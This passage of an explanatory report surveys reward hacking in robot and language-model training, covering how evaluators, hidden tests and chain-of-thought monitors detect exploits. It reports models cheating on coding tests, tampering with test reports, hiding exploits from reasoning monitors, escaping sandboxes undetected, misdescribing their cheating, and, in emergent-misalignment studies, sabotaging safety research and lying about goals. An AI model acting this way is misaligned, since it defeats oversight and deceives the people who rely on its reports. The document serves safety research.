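| Which answer about a long passage is right (Wen and colleagues) | Up to 3 minutes | $1.50–3 | Experienced readers |
| Whether a program is correct (Wen and colleagues) | Up to 10 minutes | $1–9 | Students with Python experience |

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, which explains the ranges in pay. After the model was trained, the evaluators still accepted almost half of its wrong programs and about two-thirds of its wrong answers about passages.

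### What more views, time or expertise would fix

Adding a camera angle helps when the decisive evidence is hidden from one camera but visible from another. The clearest measurements of this come from models trained to judge robot video, not from people. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested a reward model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. The model judged 83.9% correctly with one camera view and 92.8% with several. The researchers attribute the gap to objects disappearing from view. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 judges less accurate. Extra cameras helped four versions of the Robo-Dopamine model, though part of the gain came because the single-camera test fed the same image into inputs designed for different cameras.

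A person watching a video of a robot cannot see how much force its motors apply, and would need sensor readings to judge it. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from the standard rewards for their simulated robots.

People rating a language model may not see a full error log or what happens after the user takes its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the second case with a shopping assistant, using another language model to play the customer. When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of the purchases until it became negative. For example, the assistant falsely claimed that televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, training raised both satisfaction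 and true value. False claims could not improve that outcome because the simulation did not depend on what the assistant had said. In a separate study with real people, training with simulated outcomes also improved both measures.

More time helps when the evidence is available but takes effort to examine. The correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the evaluators could probably have avoided many of their errors. The researchers did not test longer limits, which would raise the price of judgments that already cost dollars. For robots, time matters mostly when a clip is too short to follow. Christiano and colleagues suggest short, confusing clips may be why human feedback failed to teach a policy to pass the first level of the game Q*bert. Watching the grasping robot for longer from the same angle would have helped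 little.

Judging simple robot tasks also seems to require less expertise than judging programs. In a simulated navigation task, Balsells and colleagues found that feedback from non-experts worked as well as that from experts. Judging a program requires programming skill. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had that skill, but the trained model still misled them. Better tests or more careful code review might have caught more of the errors.

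Even capable evaluators may give unreliable preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pairs of texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment with reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the preference labels before the reward signal lost half its strength, yet the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

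Giving evaluators more time, views or expertise may also fail to help when they prefer the wrong thing. A ChatGPT user who likes being agreed with might still press thumbs-up after reading the answer twice. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

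## Detecting exploits from behaviour and from written reasoning

Someone looking for an exploit can use evidence that played no part in the reward. After training a robot on camera images, an engineer can read each drawer's position from the simulator. A language model developer can run tests that were not used in training. Both can also spend much longer examining a single rollout than the evaluators who give feedback during training.

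### What simulators, sensors and cameras reveal

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, and engineers can withhold these positions from the policy and the reward. *CriticHack* used them to expose wrong-object failures that neither the success rate nor the reward model's overall accuracy had revealed. But engineers still have to choose what to measure, and a program that records only how far the middle drawer opened will not show that the arm pulled the upper one.

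Simulator data can also mislead when the simulator has a bug. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid to keep a plane alive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned them a high reward. Their survival times would have looked excellent in a log, but a few seconds of video would have shown that the plane wasn't moving.

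On a real robot, an extra sensor can provide some of the information that a simulator would. A pressure sensor in the fingers could show that a hand only appears to hold an object. It would not show that the robot had opened the wrong drawer, because pulling either handle produces much the same pressure. Engineers would need a position sensor on each drawer to detect that.

People reviewing video can notice behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as a robot pushing a box it was supposed to lift. They are more likely to miss an exploit that looks like competent motion. If a robot opens the wrong drawer, for example, the video still shows a smooth reach, a firm grip and a drawer sliding open, and reviewers can only spot the mistake if they know the instruction.

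A trial on hardware is the best test for exploits that depend on false physics. The humanoid robot that made a box fly into its hand inside a world model could not do so at a real table. Rare exploits are harder to rule out this way because each trial takes time. If n independent trials contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^{1/n}

at 95% confidence. That is 26% after 10 clean trials and 2.5% after 120. A language model can easily produce 10,000 rollouts, which would bring the limit down to 0.03%, but only if something can check them all reliably.

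### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Engineers can check whether a new policy behaves unusually even when nobody can measure the true outcome. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have confirmed to be acceptable though not the best possible, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without using the true reward.

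The researchers trained policies of different sizes in a traffic simulator, where the policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars, and an epidemic simulator, where it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules. Neither task involves a robot, though controlling simulated cars is close to robot control. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

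The detectors run the new policy and stop at regular intervals. At each stop, they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance. For a finite set of actions a, with probabilities P(a) under one policy and Q(a) under the other, Pan and colleagues' version is

½ Σ_a (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

The distance is 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the trusted policy has an 80% chance of keeping the current distancing rules, a 10% chance of tightening them and a 10% chance of relaxing them. If the new policy has an 80% chance of tightening them and a 10% chance of each other action, the distance is 0.33. A detector takes the mean or the range of these distances over the rollout. Another detector uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each policy's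 probabilities with the average of the two.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show the best F-1 score any detector reached and the F-1 score from flagging every policy, calculated from the number of problematic policies.

| Flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Best F-1 | F-1 from flagging everything |
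|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
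| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The F-1 scores overstate how well the detectors work. On the first task, the best detector did no better than flagging everything. The samples are also small, so an AUROC of 81% on that task means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

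In one exploit from the third row, larger policies stopped their cars on the slip road instead of merging, which kept the main road fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck. The two detectors that average over the rollout did barely better than guessing on this task, possibly because averaging dilutes a short but extreme difference in behaviour, although Pan and colleagues do not test this.

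A detector of this kind looks for behaviour that differs from the trusted policy's, so it can also flag a policy that has found a better way to do the task. It is likely to miss an exploit that the trusted policy already shows. *CriticHack*'s starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in some rollouts, so a trained policy that does it more often may not look very different at any single step.

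Checking that proxy and true reward usually rise together is not enough to detect exploits. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two over 30 rollouts in most cases where training had reduced the true reward. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for early ones, so a check made early in training would overstate the later correlation.

### Hidden tests, transcripts and direct questions

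A language model's rollouts are easier to store and search than a robot's because its behaviour consists of text and commands. The simplest way to detect exploits in programs is to run a second set of tests that the model has never seen. A program that only returns stored answers will fail them, as happened with EleutherAI's secure checks. Hidden tests are less useful when a task has no checkable answer, and a failed test could indicate either an exploit or an ordinary bug.

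Some exploits cannot be seen in a single transcript. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a customer service agent, one missing rating link could have been an oversight, so they subtracted the rate of missing links for friendly customers from the rate for hostile ones. Robot engineers can make the same kind of comparison, for instance by swapping two cubes and checking whether the robot goes to the named cube or to that cube's old position.

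When tests are not enough, developers can have another model read the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this for its cybersecurity tests, in which models break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal. Every model tested for this behaviour attempted it without being prompted to. These results are about finished models gaming tasks.

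AISI's model judge read each model's reasoning and actions. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. Because it can miss cases, they treat its counts as a lower bound. People also review the transcripts for published capability results. Ordinary security software revealed one attempt. The model had been given a faulty test that was impossible to solve, and it set off an alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

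Asking the models what they had done was unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to exploit the reward, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, but a developer who relied on their answers would still have missed many of the cases visible in the transcripts.

### What written reasoning adds

A transcript of actions can show that a model changed a test file, but it may not show whether the model was repairing a broken test or trying to avoid writing a working program. The chain of thought can make this clear, which is why Baker and colleagues' monitor at OpenAI caught far more exploits when it could read the reasoning.

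OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this more broadly, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it exploited a reward. The evaluations take three forms:

- Researchers change one thing in the environment, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find the effect of the change in the reasoning.
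- For problems with few possible solutions, they check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- For behaviour they can measure independently, such as an exploit in a coding task, they check whether the monitor can predict it.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can therefore match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. Asking follow-up questions helped too, mostly because of the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

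Monitorability varied by type of behaviour and was very low on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy. This gap is serious because a second test suite cannot detect flattery either.

AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely produced any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Outside evaluators face this limit, but developers usually do not.

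A model that mentions exploits more often does not necessarily use them more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models trained with reinforcement learning wrote about ways to score highly without doing the task more often than earlier models did. They could not tell whether the earlier models had failed to consider these options or had considered them without writing them down.

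### Penalising what a model writes

Baker and colleagues subtracted reward whenever a monitor found an exploit in a model's reasoning. With enough pressure on the reasoning, the model continued to exploit the reward but no longer revealed its intention there, so the monitor became much less useful.

Google later found a similar effect when it analysed an existing training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty meant for exploits also accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its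 solutions associated with exploits became 26% more frequent. The share of exploits it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of exploits grew by 26%, these numbers mean that unmentioned exploits roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone who judged the run by the words in its written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that exploits were disappearing.

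In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Training can affect a model's written reasoning even without penalising it directly. OpenAI notes that length limits encourage models to write less, and that models may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low reward. However, monitorability did not get meaningfully worse in the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined in 2025.

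### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the method promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than they had expected, which suggests that the concern was justified.

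Detecting exploits from written reasoning depends partly on how much a model needs to write. In a study described by the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down could also work out a more complicated exploit without leaving a record, though the experiment did not test this.

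Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the test used explicit instructions, it does not measure how often models leave content out unprompted.

AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions, by telling the models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer, unnamed model, so it has not risen steadily. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so its undetected escapes made up only about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version of this model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly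 all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

This result matters because monitoring actions is an obvious fallback if written reasoning becomes less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. Wang and co-authors measured two abilities similar to those in AISI's tests, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.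 The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

This does not directly contradict OpenAI's finding from 2025. The earlier study measured how well monitors performed, and the later one measured abilities in models that could make the monitors fail. A model can have such an ability for some time before it affects a monitor's results.

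Developers can also examine the activity inside a network, even when the model writes nothing. Papadatos and Freedman's classifier detected sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. OpenAI considers such methods a complement to reading the chain of thought and suggests comparing both on the same evaluations. These methods could also be used on robot policies, which are neural networks too. But a classifier usually has to learn from labelled examples, so it is better suited to known exploits than to new ones.

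### Do robots write down their reasons?

Some robot policies produce plans. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives Hi Robot and HAMSTER as examples. In both, a pretrained vision-language model plans at a high level and a lower level controls the movement. Diffusion-VLA feeds a language model's reasoning into the process that generates movements. In π₀, by contrast, a vision-language model interprets the scene and a separate network generates the motion, which does not require a written plan.

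A robot's plan may be less informative than a coding agent's chain of thought. A coding agent uses the same network to write its reasoning and its commands, and both are text. In a robot whose planner is separate from the network that controls movement, the planner can correctly output "open the middle drawer" while the arm opens the upper one. If training changes only the movement network, as it did in *CriticHack*, an exploit can develop in a part of the system that writes no text, and a monitor that reads the plan would find no problem.

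A written description of the movement would not necessarily help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, acting as a judge, described fingers pulling on a handle that the gripper had missed. Engineers therefore need to test each robot to see whether its plan matches its motion. They could keep the scene the same, change the plan from one drawer to the other and see whether the arm follows. They could also compare the object named in the plan with the one that moved. If the plan names the wrong drawer, the planner made the mistake; otherwise, the error came after planning.

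### Which exploits are easier to find in each setting

In robotics, the easiest exploits to find are those that depend on errors in the simulator's physics, provided that someone can safely run the policy on hardware. If the box stays on the table when the policy runs on a real robot, that is clear evidence of an exploit, and nobody needs to know what the policy computed. There is no equivalent check for a language model that alters a test file, because the same commands also work outside training.

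Software tampering by a language model is easier to detect than most robot exploits are on video, because the commands are recorded and a program can compare the test files before and after a rollout. Written reasoning is most useful when the same command could be either a legitimate repair or an exploit. A robot policy rarely produces written reasoning, so engineers have to vary the scene and infer what the policy responds to.

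Neither robot control nor language model training has a general advantage in detecting behaviour that looks competent but has the wrong target. A simulator's object positions immediately show when a robot has chosen the wrong drawer, and hidden tests show when a program works only on known inputs. Without these measurements, it is easy to accept a smooth movement or a tidy program as correct.

Sycophancy and persuasive errors are harder to detect than a robot that only seems to hold an object. An extra camera or sensor can show that the robot isn't holding the object, but a reviewer who already has a language model's complete answer has no equivalent check. In OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning also gave little sign of sycophancy.

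## Whether a learned exploit spreads to other behaviour

If a robot controller trained only to open drawers learns to exploit its reward by opening the wrong drawer, the damage stays within that task because the controller does nothing else. A language model uses the same network to write programs, answer questions and operate software, so training that makes it more likely to cheat on a unit test also changes the parameters it uses for everything else.

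A model that has learned an exploit might also exploit rewards in tasks it never trained on, or it might behave harmfully where there is no reward to gain, for example by lying about its goals. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that results from narrow training. The evidence is much more consistent for the first kind of spread than for the second.

### Anthropic's coding experiment

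The best-known evidence for emergent misalignment from exploits comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and co-authors gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in Claude's real training.

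Golechha, Black and Bloom list the three exploits in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*: quitting before the tests ran, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and altering the test report so that failures appeared as passes.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists the new behaviours, which included sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitoring, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. According to Evoke Security (2025), the model hid its true intentions in 50% of responses and sabotaged code meant to detect exploits 12% of the time.

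The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one of the model's lies. When someone asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to help people.

Anthropic tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

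A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, developers add an instruction that presents the exploit as acceptable, and they leave it out when people use the model. Anthropic's model still learned to exploit the reward, but its misalignment was 75–90% lower. Strict warnings against cheating raised misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

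### From minor exploits to serious ones

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested whether harmless exploits could have similar effects. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. The examples showed an assistant exploiting low-stakes tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also exploited new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some became misaligned in other ways.

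Africa and Holmes trained three newer models on the same kind of data. All three learned to game the measures used to score tasks, but only one became clearly more misaligned on unrelated questions. When the prompt asked for exploits, the share of misaligned answers from Qwen3.6-27B rose from 12% before training to 30% after. The rate barely changed for Gemma-4-31B and stayed at zero for OLMo-3.1-32B.

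Another experiment tested directly whether a model trained on cheating that causes minor harm would also cheat when doing so causes serious harm. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on example answers to about 750 invented tasks. The answers earned the highest reward, by cheating if necessary, and the cheating caused only minor harm. The researchers then tested the model on tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and avoiding detection. In one task, a drone earned points for each hot spot it found at a warehouse fire. It could score more by lighting new fires with a welding torch and deleting the torch from its log.

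Successful exploitation of these tasks rose from 28% to 78%. Even when the training tasks had no oversight to evade, the rate rose from 23% to 50%, although the smaller GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant increase in that case. However, a language model had written all the tasks in one format, and every prompt explained how the reward was calculated. Real tasks differ more from one another, so exploits may spread less easily between them.

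These studies used demonstrations, which can teach a model an exploit it would not have found itself. EleutherAI's fine-tuned models, which also used exploits that were not in their training data, have the same limitation.

### Three attempts to repeat Anthropic's result

Three later studies used reinforcement learning on models with public weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open software. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, adapted from *ImpossibleBench*. Yudelson and Ivanov used a more varied set of coding tasks and let their models discover the exploits.

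| Experiment | Models | Source of information about exploits | Misalignment beyond exploits | Effect of inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Documents or prompts | Rose on all measures | Reduced it by 75–90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompts or both | Rose inconsistently | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with added documents in some runs | Rose clearly | Prevented most of the rise |
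| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | The models' own attempts | Almost none | Not tested |

Golechha and colleagues found most of the misalignment in two tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at this test, but its misalignment rates on the other three tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%.

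Jose and Stastny's results were closer to Anthropic's. Misalignment rose as the exploits appeared, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always signalled success. Both models also tried more exploits in new environments, but they scored about zero on nearly all of Anthropic's misalignment tests. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was terrible and forbidden. The model kept cheating but did not become misaligned in other ways.

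### Does the model learn that it is a bad model?

Golechha and colleagues describe the leading explanation as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". A language model is trained on many texts in which cheating goes together with dishonesty, so rewarding it for cheating may strengthen the whole character it associates with cheating. Permission to cheat removes this association, because doing what the developers allow does not imply being dishonest elsewhere.

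Jose and Stastny tested whether they could break this link in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting exploits as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described exploits favourably, even when challenged, but learning to cheat made it more misaligned than it did without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. How a model describes an exploit is therefore poor evidence of how the exploit will spread. Another set of documents associated exploits with judging actions by their consequences, and this association carried over to the model's ethical answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

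Critics of the experiments say the training data is artificial. Documents about "reward hacking" may teach a model to see many different tricks as one trait of a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov think this could partly explain why their models, which saw no such documents, did not become misaligned. Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents raised misalignment in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning. But Jose and Stastny also saw misalignment in runs without documents, so the documents cannot be the whole cause. The prompts in those runs still described the exploits, which prompts in ordinary training would not do.

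Yudelson and Ivanov's explanation is that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a character. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up, and they missed others that the researchers considered obvious. The researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. Both models were capable of emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning them on insecure code produced it.

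Anthropic's later study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, suggests an outcome between these two. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. A model like this may cause serious harm whenever harm raises its score, even if it isn't malicious in every situation.

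### What an inoculation prompt can leave behind

The success of inoculation does not prove the character explanation either. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites the objection that training with a fixed prompt ties the behaviour to that prompt, so the behaviour seems to disappear when the prompt is left out. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models used an exploit nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

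Dubiński and colleagues found that related prompts can bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers when prompted to be "maximally truth-seeking", although the same prompt had no such effect on the original model. In other tests, even instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt triggered the unwanted behaviour.

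This problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own rollouts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt in tests, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. Anthropic's experiment had both features, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

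The meaning of the prompt also matters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programs that passed only the visible test. Instructions that asked for such programs reduced later cheating far more than unrelated instructions did. Both kinds should have worked equally well if the effect came only from changing the prompt. Small changes in wording can also weaken the effect. In a test of sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

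Africa and Holmes propose a prompt that users cannot type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, teach the model to associate it with the unwanted behaviour, use the token as the inoculation prompt and remove it before release. After they trained Qwen on exploits, typed requests for such behaviour produced misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 14.7% after inoculation in plain English. The method failed against sycophancy. It also hides the behaviour without deleting it, and an attacker with access to the weights could partly recover it in two of the three models.

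### Would a robot's exploit spread?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an exploit that a multi-task robot learns on one task spreads to others. *CriticHack*'s wrong-object failures carried over from simulation to a physical arm, but the task was the same. *RoboAlign* (2026) warns that training on unsafe movements could bias vision-language-action models towards unsafe actions, but does not test this. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) may be the closest work, but it studies narrow fine-tuning rather than exploits of a robot's reward.

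To test whether an exploit spreads, researchers could train two copies of a vision-language-action model on a drawer task. One copy would be rewarded even when it chose the wrong drawer, and the other would receive a correct reward. Both would then attempt tasks outside the training set, such as putting a named cup in a box, while sensors recorded which object moved. If only the first copy chose wrong objects more often than it did before training, the exploit would have spread.

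The researchers would also need tests that offer no reward. They could measure whether the robot stops when told to, keeps away from people or obeys a limit on force. If the model can still answer questions in words, they could give it the misalignment tests used on language models. Without these tests, they could not distinguish a habit of choosing wrong objects from a wider change in behaviour.

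The comparison needs a copy trained with the correct reward because ordinary training can also make a robot worse at following instructions. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) found that training vision-language-action models only to predict actions led them to grasp objects almost regardless of the instruction. A robot that picks up the wrong cup after drawer training may simply have lost some of its ability to connect words with objects.

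Such a test is feasible on hardware, though slow. Researchers would need about 200 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-object failures from 10% to 20%. They would also need several training runs for each reward, since the language model results varied widely between runs.

If the character explanation is right, many robot exploits may spread less than cheating on code does, because texts describe overwriting a test as dishonest, while opening the wrong drawer looks like a mistake. A robot policy might learn to ignore object names in general without learning anything like malice.

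### Which robots could be inoculated

An inoculation prompt works only if the policy can connect the instruction with the behaviour. A controller that receives only camera images and joint readings has no text input. Adding one would not help unless the network had learned what the words mean. Africa and Holmes note that meaningless prompts inoculate poorly.

Inoculation can work even if the policy does not obey the instruction before training starts. One of the models that Wichers and colleagues used had no instruction training, and none of their prompts made it cheat before fine-tuning. Inoculation still reduced its cheating afterwards. But this model had already learned language from text, and the fine-tuning could build on that.

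Vision-language-action models are the best candidates among robots, provided they still respond to language after learning to move. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to preserve this ability. The method keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the original vision-language model, and trains the model to name the direction of a movement as well as perform it. On two kinds of real robot, models trained this way handled new targets and layouts better than models trained by ordinary imitation. Dalal and colleagues did not test inoculation.

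For the drawer task, an inoculation prompt could say that opening any drawer counts as success. Opening the upper drawer would then be correct, so training would be less likely to teach the robot to ignore the word "middle". After training, engineers would remove the prompt and check whether the robot opened the drawer they named. They could write the prompt only if they already knew about the exploit, and a robot that grasps whatever is in front of it would probably ignore the prompt too.

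## Correcting the reward with the policy's own failures

An inoculation prompt changes what a model learns from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. Engineers can also repair the reward itself, using the policy's rollouts to find the errors. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, so if exploiting an error raises the score, recent rollouts will probably contain examples of it. Engineers label those rollouts correctly, update the reward and continue training. Amigo and colleagues repaired a world model in the same way, using recordings of exploits that worked in the model but failed on a real robot.

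### Counting every state the robot visits as a failure

A classifier that recognises success needs examples of failure too. Engineers usually collect these before training the policy, from random movements or an operator's deliberate mistakes. As the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike any of these examples, and the classifier may wrongly score some of them as successes.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that takes its examples of failure from the policy:

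1. A person supplies examples of the finished task, such as images of a block at its target.
2. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm stores every state it visits.
3. The classifier learns to tell the success examples from the visited states, all of which count as failures.
4. The policy trains to reach states that the classifier scores highly, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy finds an odd arm position that the classifier mistakes for success, images of that position become failure examples in the next round, and their score falls. The policy and the classifier are therefore trained against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

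This seems to punish the policy for succeeding, since real successes also join the failures. But the classifier then sees the same kind of image under both labels. If it trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, its best possible output for a state s is

D(s) = p_success(s) / (p_success(s) + p_policy(s)),

where p_success(s) and p_policy(s) are the frequencies of s among the success examples and the visited states. An exploit that resembles no success example has p_success = 0, so its score should fall to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that all successes look alike. When they make up 10% of visited states, they score 1/1.1, or 0.91. When the policy does nothing but succeed, they score 0.5. Real success loses some of its score but still beats the exploit.

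VICE also separates the value of success from how often the policy achieves it. Its classifier has the fixed form

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where p_θ is the learned part and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ − log π. As the policy becomes more likely to take the successful action, π grows and D falls towards 0.5, but p_θ can stay high. In theory, training settles where the classifier can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the examples.

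Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose examples of failure came from a random policy, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five simulated runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
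| Walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

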